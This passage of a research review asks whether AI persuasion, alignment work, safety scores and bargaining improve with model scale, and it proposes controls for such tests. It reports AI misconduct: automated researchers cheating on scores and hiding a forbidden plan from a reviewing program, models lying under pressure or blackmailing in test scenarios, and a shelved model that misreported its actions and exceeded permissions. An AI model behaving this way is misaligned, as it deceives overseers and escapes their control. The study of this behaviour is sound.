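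Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. This can be checked against their data in a limited way, because Grok 4 took part in both experiments. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was 1.0 points behind Grok 4 in August, and its successor GPT-5 was 3.8 points ahead in November. Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 points with Sonnet 4 to 6.0 with Sonnet 4.5. Both changes are consistent with newer releases being more persuasive. But the change for GPT is about as large as its margin of error, and in November the models argued against each participant's existing view, which they had not done in August.

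The ranking by company was more stable. In both experiments, Claude was the most persuasive overall and Grok was among the least, although xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a difficult general-knowledge test. The models refused to persuade in only one conversation across both experiments, so refusals don't explain the differences.

But even the November ranking depended on the prompt:

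| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the other prompt, which Chen and colleagues had copied from the earlier British experiments. In August, GPT-4.1 had also been less persuasive with the copied prompt. A study that used only one of these prompts could have ranked GPT-5 either first or below Grok 4, depending on which prompt it used.

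These results also cast some doubt on the idea that information density makes models more persuasive. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive, while those in which the model urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, were associated with much larger changes of opinion. It is unclear which caused which, since a model may suggest a petition only after the listener has started to agree. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the model made.

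### Beating expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people, including competitive debaters. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. The listeners typed to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and the control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

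| Human persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. The last figure for the AI's lead comes from the second experiment alone, while the others combine three.

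Limiting the AI's speed and length eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers then limited the AI to about 55 words per reply, with each reply arriving after 92 seconds. Its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to 1.6, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

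Because listeners were assigned at random, the limits must have caused the loss. Length and delay changed together, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The number of claims closely tracked persuasion across both human and AI groups, but the experiment does not prove that it was the reason for the loss.

AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers who had fundraised for the charity before increased them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. If so, even persuasion may not be a single skill.

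The changes in attitude had mostly faded five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

### Why beating people doesn't show a trend

The comparison with experts shows how persuasive several models are, but not how persuasiveness changes with size. If every model with 8 billion parameters or more moved people by 13 points, all of them would beat the debaters even though size made no difference. None of the four experiments compared models that differed only in size. In the 2024 study, models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were already about as persuasive as the human authors.

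Comparing studies from different years doesn't solve this problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models can match people. In the 2026 experiments, AI was clearly more persuasive than people. Models had improved by then, but the prompts, the format and the human competitors had also changed. In the meta-analysis, the choice of model had no significant effect when considered separately, though seven studies are too few to rule one out.

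The speed limit is another reason for caution about claiming that persuasion improves with scale. Small models can also write long replies quickly, so an advantage that comes from writing more may not require a large model. Scale could still help if larger models know more relevant facts or choose better ones. Testing chat-tuned models of several sizes under the same word limit would show whether larger models persuade more people without writing more.

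### How this compares with bargaining

Larger size seems to help in both persuasion and negotiation partly by preventing basic failures. The smallest models wander off topic when persuading, and in Zhu, Sun and colleagues' comparison of model sizes in negotiation, the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded its budget more often than the 14-billion one. Targeted training can also outweigh a large difference in size in both fields. But the persuasion experiments separate the effects of scale and post-training better than the negotiation experiments do, and cover a much wider range of compute.

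Unlike shares of a surplus, persuasion scores can rise for every model at once, because each model has its own listeners. This no longer holds when models compete for the same listener. If rival campaigns both upgrade their chatbots, a voter who talks to both may end up with about the same views she started with.

None of these experiments tested whether the best persuaders are also the best bargainers. The closest comparison uses related models from the same two companies. GPT-5 ranked far above Claude Opus 4.5 at haggling over a price in PieArena, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far more persuasive than GPT-5 when both were instructed to argue with information. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was slightly more persuasive, so whether the two rankings agree depends on the instructions as well as the models.

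## Whether alignment-related tasks improve with capability

A language model can be good at alignment work without being aligned. Alignment work, such as finding flaws in other models, judging arguments and running safety experiments, draws on much the same knowledge and reasoning as other research. Aligned behaviour, such as telling the truth under pressure and staying within instructions, depends mostly on a model's tendencies. A new model might catch more of another model's lies than its predecessor did and also tell more lies itself. The claim that alignment improves with scale therefore needs separate evidence for alignment work and aligned behaviour.

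### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether a model can do alignment research. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals).

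For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier papers, devised a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, saw how it scored on three to five safety benchmarks, and tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

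A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, so a method has to raise the score on every benchmark to get more than zero. Fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 give (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or 0.37, while 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give zero. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model and training on benchmark questions. They also disqualified any method that significantly lowered the small model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

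For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' work in AI safety. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both raised the safety score and passed the check on general capability.

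They do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the automated researchers tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each. Picking the best of 150 methods also inflates the winner's score. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas than these 28 people.

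The main experiments used only one model as the researcher, so they can't show whether a more capable model does this work better. Repeating them with several generations of Claude would test this. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on Epoch's index (158 to 156). After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a set of alignment audits, compared with 72% for the released version. So a slightly weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one, but this trial didn't compare different researcher models either.

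Chen and colleagues also found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its proposals. A more capable researcher might find better methods and also be better at hiding such plans.

The ten failures were relatively easy to work on because benchmarks showed whether a fix had succeeded. Much alignment research has no such check, so success at reducing sycophancy is weak evidence about that kind of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research in those areas could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that a model is aligned.

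### Judging a debate

Debate is a proposed way for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

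| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The results are weaker than the title suggests. People improved significantly, from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made sure that about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Their final score is not clearly better than guessing. People who instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for one answer, did not improve at all.

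Among the models in the table, GPT-5.2 improved significantly and Gemma got significantly worse. The other changes could be due to chance. Most of the commercial models already knew the answers, so they had little room to improve. When Carro and colleagues told the models to start from an assigned belief about the topic, which was false half the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved significantly. Some weaker models can therefore correct their judgments through debate.

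After the debate, the commercial models were far more accurate than Gemma, as we would expect if judging improves with capability. But they were also more accurate before it, so much of the difference comes from knowledge rather than skill at judging arguments. The change from a judge's first answer to its second does not clearly track capability. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and small open models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments.

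### Which safety scores rise with the general factor

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did the standard analysis for aligned behaviour in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting an increase in capability as progress in safety. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance, as its general capability. They then calculated the rank correlation between general capability and each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher always meant safer.

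| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what people consider ethical | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Treating people of different groups equally | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
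| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like additional capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues examine Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena) as an alignment benchmark, while *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* uses its ratings to measure the capability of bargaining agents.

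The table suggests that scores rise with capability on tests of knowledge but not on tests of behaviour. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI tests whether it does wrong in a game when given the chance. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction may hold, but advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability because intuition is unreliable. The benchmark in the last row scores models lower for having dangerous knowledge, so scores on it will almost certainly fall as models learn more.

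### Whether such gains are real

A safety score that rises with capability may measure nothing except capability. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence,

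Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.0925. The second model looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 0.955 correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20.

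A safety gain can be real even if greater capability caused it. If a larger model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, fewer patients come to harm, whether or not the company was trying to improve safety. Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They write that if a benchmark captures a desirable property and scores on it rise with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property. They conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve.

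The objection still means that a company can't cite a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence that its safety training worked. A gain in one property also doesn't make a model safer overall if its knowledge of cyberattacks has grown too. But the correlation can't show that a benchmark measures only capability, since companies that train carefully for mathematics may also train carefully for safety.

### Models of 2024 and 2025

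The chat models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. The closest update, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability by combining MMLU with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44).

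The second correlation weakened when the researchers tested more models. Across 40 models it was −0.16, and among the 19 new ones alone it was 0.07. The correlation between capability and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the sample grew. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so even the direction of these relationships is uncertain. Differences between individual models are much clearer. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

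Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among their first seven models, scores on two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

A model can also score as safe because it is not capable enough to do harm. One of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, asks a model to carry out harmful tasks with several steps and counts a failed attempt as safe. The safest of the 18 models on this measure was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which scored 0.89. The 70-billion version scored 0.78, but it may only be better at completing the tasks. Llama 3.3, a later model with the same 70 billion parameters, scored 0.39. The change between releases therefore made a larger difference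 to the score than a ninefold difference in size, although the researchers ran each model only once.

Two other studies find little connection between capability and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and LMArena rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but one of the worst safety scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, behaved much better. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues varied strategic and non-strategic details of situations in which 23 models could break rules. The influence of the strategic details did not change with capability, though there was some evidence that more capable models responded more to conflicts between goals.

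Aligned behaviours may still form a general factor of their own. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) applies PCA to 37 behaviours and finds that all except self-preservation load positively on the first component. A model that behaves well in one respect tends to behave well in others, perhaps because its developer trained it carefully. The paper does not establish whether alignment improves from one release to the next.

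### Knowing the truth and telling it

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that lies from one that is mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It first gives a model a task that creates a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement. It then asks neutral questions about the same fact, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020, to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its statement contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts.

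Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. Lie rates also varied widely among the leading models of the time, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. PieArena found similarly large differences in lying among strong negotiators.

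The scoring may exaggerate the decline in honesty. A model can't lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it, and the benchmark doesn't count such cases as lies. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about half of the facts and lies about half of those, for a lie rate of 25%. A larger one has consistent beliefs about 90% and lies about 40% of those, for a lie rate of 36%. The larger model appears less honest, although it lies less often when it has a belief. Calculating the lie rate only over facts the model has a consistent belief about would remove this effect. Even so, the results don't support the idea that honesty comes automatically with scale.

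Training can improve a model's behaviour without making the model larger, as it did with the Qwen3 buyer trained to haggle. The automated researchers reduced deception in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, after about half an hour of training and with no significant loss on the general benchmarks.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 and 2023, some researchers worried that larger models would get worse at certain tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, which awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually did so, while larger ones more often corrected the mistake. In another, the model had to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the examples it saw, all the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost,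 and larger models tended to judge the final bet by whether it had won.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. A larger model may rely more on text it has memorised than on its instructions, or imitate bad patterns in its training data more faithfully. It may also mistake an easier task for the real one, or infer the wrong rule from correct examples.

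*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that the declines on six of the 11 tasks reversed once models became large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task either recovered or stayed flat. On TruthfulQA too, larger models at first repeated more misconceptions, then still larger ones repeated fewer, which is how the benchmark came to have a correlation of 0.81 with capability. But on one of the prize tasks, which tested whether a model would obey an instruction to ignore later instructions, performance improved with size before getting worse.

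A trend among models from one period may therefore not continue in the next. The negative correlation for sycophancy in *Safetywashing* could reverse, as the one for TruthfulQA did, and a positive correlation could reverse too. Research on such declines has since turned to reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer.

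### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. But it was better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

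Greater persistence could explain both the unauthorised actions and the finished tasks. A model that gives up too easily leaves work undone, while one that never gives up may use tools without permission. This is the hill-shaped pattern from the earlier formulas. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, also described a trade-off, but the company has not yet established what caused the decline.

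The case shows that a newer model can be more capable and less aligned than its predecessor, but it does not show a trend. If alignment varied at random between releases, about half of new models would be less aligned than their predecessors. Models that fail alignment tests are also more likely to be reported in the news than models that pass. The reports omit how often either model misbehaved and how the two differed in size, data and training, so we can't attribute the difference in alignment to capability.

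Other events around the same time add little evidence. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that an incident on 20 September, when an agent got around OpenAI's network restrictions, involved a different model. Mint also reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks. That fits a decline in alignment, but the earlier models may have been less able to carry out such attacks. To establish a trend, researchers would have to give the same alignment tests to many successive releases from several companies, including the ones that passed.

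## What can make scale appear to help, and a test that rules it out

Even on the same bargaining test, larger and newer models can score higher for reasons that have little to do with bargaining. Each of these confounds has a remedy, but none of the bargaining studies so far applies all the remedies.

### Broken formats and misread offers

A tester can mistake a badly formatted answer for bad bargaining. In the Scoreable Games, small models revealed their secret plans because they left out a tag. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues changed the program to accept answers with minor formatting errors. If it still found no public answer, it stopped the game, logged a failure and left that game out of the scores. This is fairer to small models, but it can inflate their scores, which cover only the games they completed. A safer rule is to publish two scores, one that counts every stopped game as a failure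 to agree and one that covers only completed games.

Runs that produce no output can widen the gap in scores even between two recent models. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which describes a way to build benchmarks with AI agents, compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 552 tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of them and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Runs without output counted as failures, and made up about 7% of GPT-5.5's runs and 10% of GPT-5.4's. Among runs with output, the pass rates were about 71% and 67%, so roughly a third of the 5.3-point gap came from runs that produced nothing.

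When models bargain in ordinary sentences, another model usually has to work out what they offered and whether they agreed. Zhu, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o for both, and five of the nine models in their tournament were also from OpenAI. If GPT-4o reads the offers of related models more accurately, or favours them when the wording is unclear, those models will look like better bargainers than they are.

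*When LLM Agents Negotiate* includes a good check for such errors. GPT-4o-mini read the terms of the deals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different company, reread a sample of 300 negotiations. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal and disagreed about the payment in only one of 276 deals. In that deal, a GPT-4o-mini bargainer had written the price per unit instead of the total. A search of all the data found four such cases, all with GPT-4o-mini as a bargainer. Four cases hardly affect the averages, but they show that reading errors can be concentrated in one weak model's negotiations.

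For looser judgments, such as counting claims or lies, people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts. In the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's counts of factual claims correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. A judge can still be biased towards one company's models when the overall correlation is high, so the tester should also compare the judge's errors for each provider or, as in PieArena, check the ranking without the judge's verdicts on its own company's models.

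Formal offers avoid most of these problems, but removing the conversation changes the test. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, the gap between flagship and baseline models in value created grew from 7.9 to 10.6 percentage points. When GPT-5-mini bought from a copy of itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Bergemann and colleagues' design is better because it keeps the conversation and makes only the offers formal.

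### Opponents, roles and prompts

Every model should play both buyer and seller, because two models can look equally good as buyers and still differ as sellers. In the sales of cars and houses, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 got almost the same discount when buying from DeepSeek-R1, but as sellers GPT-3.5 gave away 17.35% and Qwen2.5 gave away 13.09%.

Each model should also play each role both moving first and moving second. The buyer always opened in those sales, so the results can't separate the effect of being the buyer from the effect of speaking first. Turn order decided most games in NegotiationArena's token exchange, but it made little difference in the supply game, where buyers took 54.1% when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. Testers therefore can't assume that order won't matter in one game because it didn't matter in another.

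A model's score also depends on its opponent, because the model may exploit one opponent's weakness and gain nothing against another. Using a fixed panel of weak, average and strong opponents reduces this problem. At least one should be a program with published rules, since companies withdraw old commercial models and future releases need to face the same opponent. Matches between the tested models can show whether the stronger ones exploit the weaker ones.

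A single prompt can favour particular models, as the Scoreable Games showed. One number in the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In Liang and Xu's negotiations involving GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, changing the stated cost of delay moved the buyer's average share from about 26% to 67%, while changing which of the two models was the seller moved it by only about 17 points.

To control for the choice of prompt, a researcher can write several prompts in advance and give all of them to every model. Each model's average score across the prompts then describes typical use. Its score with its best prompt is closer to a measure of ability, provided the researcher chooses that prompt using separate scenarios.

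### Cases the models have seen before

The Scoreable Games adapt a teaching exercise, and PieArena uses business school cases. Some of this material may be in the models' training data, perhaps with advice on how to solve it. A model trained on more text is more likely to have seen a given case, so it could score higher by recalling it, which would look like an effect of scale.

Recent work on other benchmarks shows that this concern is realistic. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are absent from their input. On a musical harmony task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, although the instructions never mention them. The paper also describes an earlier study by Lo and Lo in which strong scores on familiar tasks fell sharply after slight changes to the requirements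 or the starting code. None of these examples involves negotiation, so it is unclear how much memorization affects bargaining scores.

New scenarios are a remedy only if they are new in substance. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a recent publication date doesn't by itself make a test clean. A case written last week can have the same structure and solution as one from an old textbook. Drawing the issues and each party's private values at random is safer, because no text could then contain the best deal. The researcher can also test models on both a well-known case and a copy of it with different names and numbers. If large models' scores drop more than small models' scores on the copy, part of the large models' lead came from memory.

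Another approach is to give every model the same practice before the test, so that earlier exposure matters less. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) calls this "train-before-test" and warns that results on reasoning tasks can depend heavily on which practice data the researcher chooses. The Qwen3 buyer trained by Liu and colleagues went from earning almost nothing to beating much larger models, so a bargaining test after practice would measure how well models learn as well as how well they bargain now.

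### Post-training and shared providers

A newer model's lead may come from its post-training. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, both compressed in the same way. The ordinary version, Llama 3.3, reached an acceptable deal in 60% of 20 games and never satisfied all six parties. A version that DeepSeek trained to reason reached an acceptable deal in 90% and satisfied all six parties in 65%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with similar reasoning training satisfied all six in 55% of its games, while an ordinary Qwen model with 72 billion parameters never did. Anyone who compared these Qwen models without knowing about the training could conclude that smaller models bargain better.

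The compression is a confound because the team stored the largest models' weights at lower precision but ran several small models uncompressed. This may have lowered the large models' scores. A fair comparison across sizes uses the same precision for every model.

The best control for post-training is to tune every base model on the same data, as in the persuasion experiments. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write practical instructions, applies one post-training recipe to snapshots of the same 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, from different points in pre-training. The snapshots differ in data and compute but not in parameter count or provider, which is close to the experiment needed to test the causal claim. The gains from post-training depended on how far pre-training had progressed, which suggests that they didn't come only from learning the expected format. The same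 design would work for bargaining.

Models from one provider also share data and methods, so they are not independent evidence. Suppose a study has 30 models, five from each of six providers, and half of the variance in bargaining scores lies between providers. For estimating an average, the number of independent models they are worth is

30 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) = 10

Differences between providers can be at least that large. When each of the nine models in the supply game played itself, provider accounted for more than half of the variance between models in the buyer's average share. An analysis therefore has to include the provider, and its margins of error have to allow for models that resemble each other.

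### One model, two scores

A scaffold can change a score as much as a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a model has to discover. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two runs used different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the test. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could save notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

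Better memory seems to have mattered more than longer reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both, the gain was still about 55 points, but the mismatch made it look two-thirds larger, at 92 points. OpenAI had already shown in July that two settings, retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation, tripled Sol's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

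In bargaining, a scaffold that stores past offers and the reasons for them could have a similar effect. A tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the benefit varies between models. PieArena's planning scaffold, for example, helped most with models that scored low without it. Every model should therefore run in the same scaffold for the main comparison. Even a shared scaffold can favour some models, since discarding hidden reasoning may penalise those trained to rely on it. A second set of results, with each provider's recommended scaffold, would show how much the ranking depends on the scaffold.

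### How scoring can create a jump

The scoring rule can make steady progress look uneven. In NegotiationArena's sale, Jeon and colleagues counted a price above 50 as a win for the seller. Suppose five models of increasing size sell at average prices of 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56, and individual prices are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 3. Their win rates are about 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. The average price rises by 3 at every step, but the win rate rises by about 14 percentage points at the first and last steps and 34 at the two in between.

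A rule that requires several successes at once has a similar effect. If each of six parties is satisfied with probability 0.6, independently of the others, all six are satisfied in only 5% of games. At 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the figure rises to 12%, 26% and 53%.

This problem was central to a well-known dispute about "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. When a model adds two long numbers, for example, exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Under partial-credit scoring, the same models improved smoothly with size.

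Later work accepted part of this argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their text prediction had improved past a certain point, even under a continuous score. Some jumps may therefore be real. An all-or-nothing score can also be the right one for a user, such as a developer who needs six signatures and gains nothing from five. Kearns cites the dispute as an example of how different metrics can lead to conflicting accounts of the same models.

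A bargaining study can avoid the problem by publishing each party's surplus in every negotiation. Readers can then see whether the surplus itself jumps at some model size or only the share of deals that pass a threshold does. They can also check whether a plateau appears only because the best models have reached the maximum score.

### Choosing the claim before the models

A good test starts with a written statement of the claim, because each version of the claim requires different models. The correlation claim requires many models from many providers, the release claim requires successive releases, and the size claim requires model families that come in several sizes. To test the causal claim, the researcher also has to keep post-training the same and, ideally, include snapshots from pre-training.

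The statement should include a number. For example, the researcher might predict that ten times the compute adds at least 5 percentage points to a model's share of the available surplus. A 95% interval entirely below 5 points would then refute the claim. Without a number, supporters could treat any small positive slope as a success.

*Benchmark Factory* states the expected direction of its results before the runs, including that the newer OpenAI model would do better. Hackenburg and colleagues also decided in advance that their main analysis would fit a single line through all the models. Registering an analysis doesn't make it the best one for every question. In their case, the line combined models that had the same tuning with models that didn't, and the two groups had different slopes.

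### The models and the games

The test would mainly compare models of five sizes from each of six providers. All 30 models would start as base models and receive the same tuning at the same numerical precision. The test would exclude distilled models where possible, although this may make it hard to find five sizes from all six providers. It would use a separate group of commercial models to test the correlation and release claims, because those are the products people use and outsiders can't retune them.

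Every model should have the same reasoning limit. In the supply game, GPT-5.2 kept 70.7% of the possible value, after losses from delay, with low reasoning effort and 78.5% with high effort. Giving large models more effort than small ones could therefore create a gap of about eight points unrelated to size.

The games would include price haggling, negotiations over several issues, and cases where no deal can benefit both sides. Models would write freely but make offers through commands. Each model would play both roles, in both turn orders, against the fixed panel, with several prompts and randomly drawn private values. If the best models came close to the maximum score, the researcher could make the games harder by narrowing the range of acceptable deals.

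Value claimed and value created need separate scores. Surplus efficiency against the fixed panel would measure value claimed, and total surplus in games with several issues would measure value created. Irrational acceptances and broken formats would have their own columns.

A further variation would separate arithmetic from bargaining by giving each model, in half of the games, a calculator that shows what any proposed deal is worth to it. Liang and Xu note that a model can agree to a loss-making deal because it miscalculates, fails to check the result, or ignores the instruction to refuse such deals. If larger models lose most of their lead in the games with calculators, they were mainly better at arithmetic.

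### A regression for bargaining skill

A regression can estimate how bargaining skill varies with several influences at once. For each model i,

Bᵢ = α + β₁ log₁₀(Cᵢ) + β₂Gᵢ + β₃Tᵢ + u₍ₚ₎ + εᵢ

- Bᵢ is the model's bargaining skill, such as its average surplus efficiency against the fixed panel, in percentage points.
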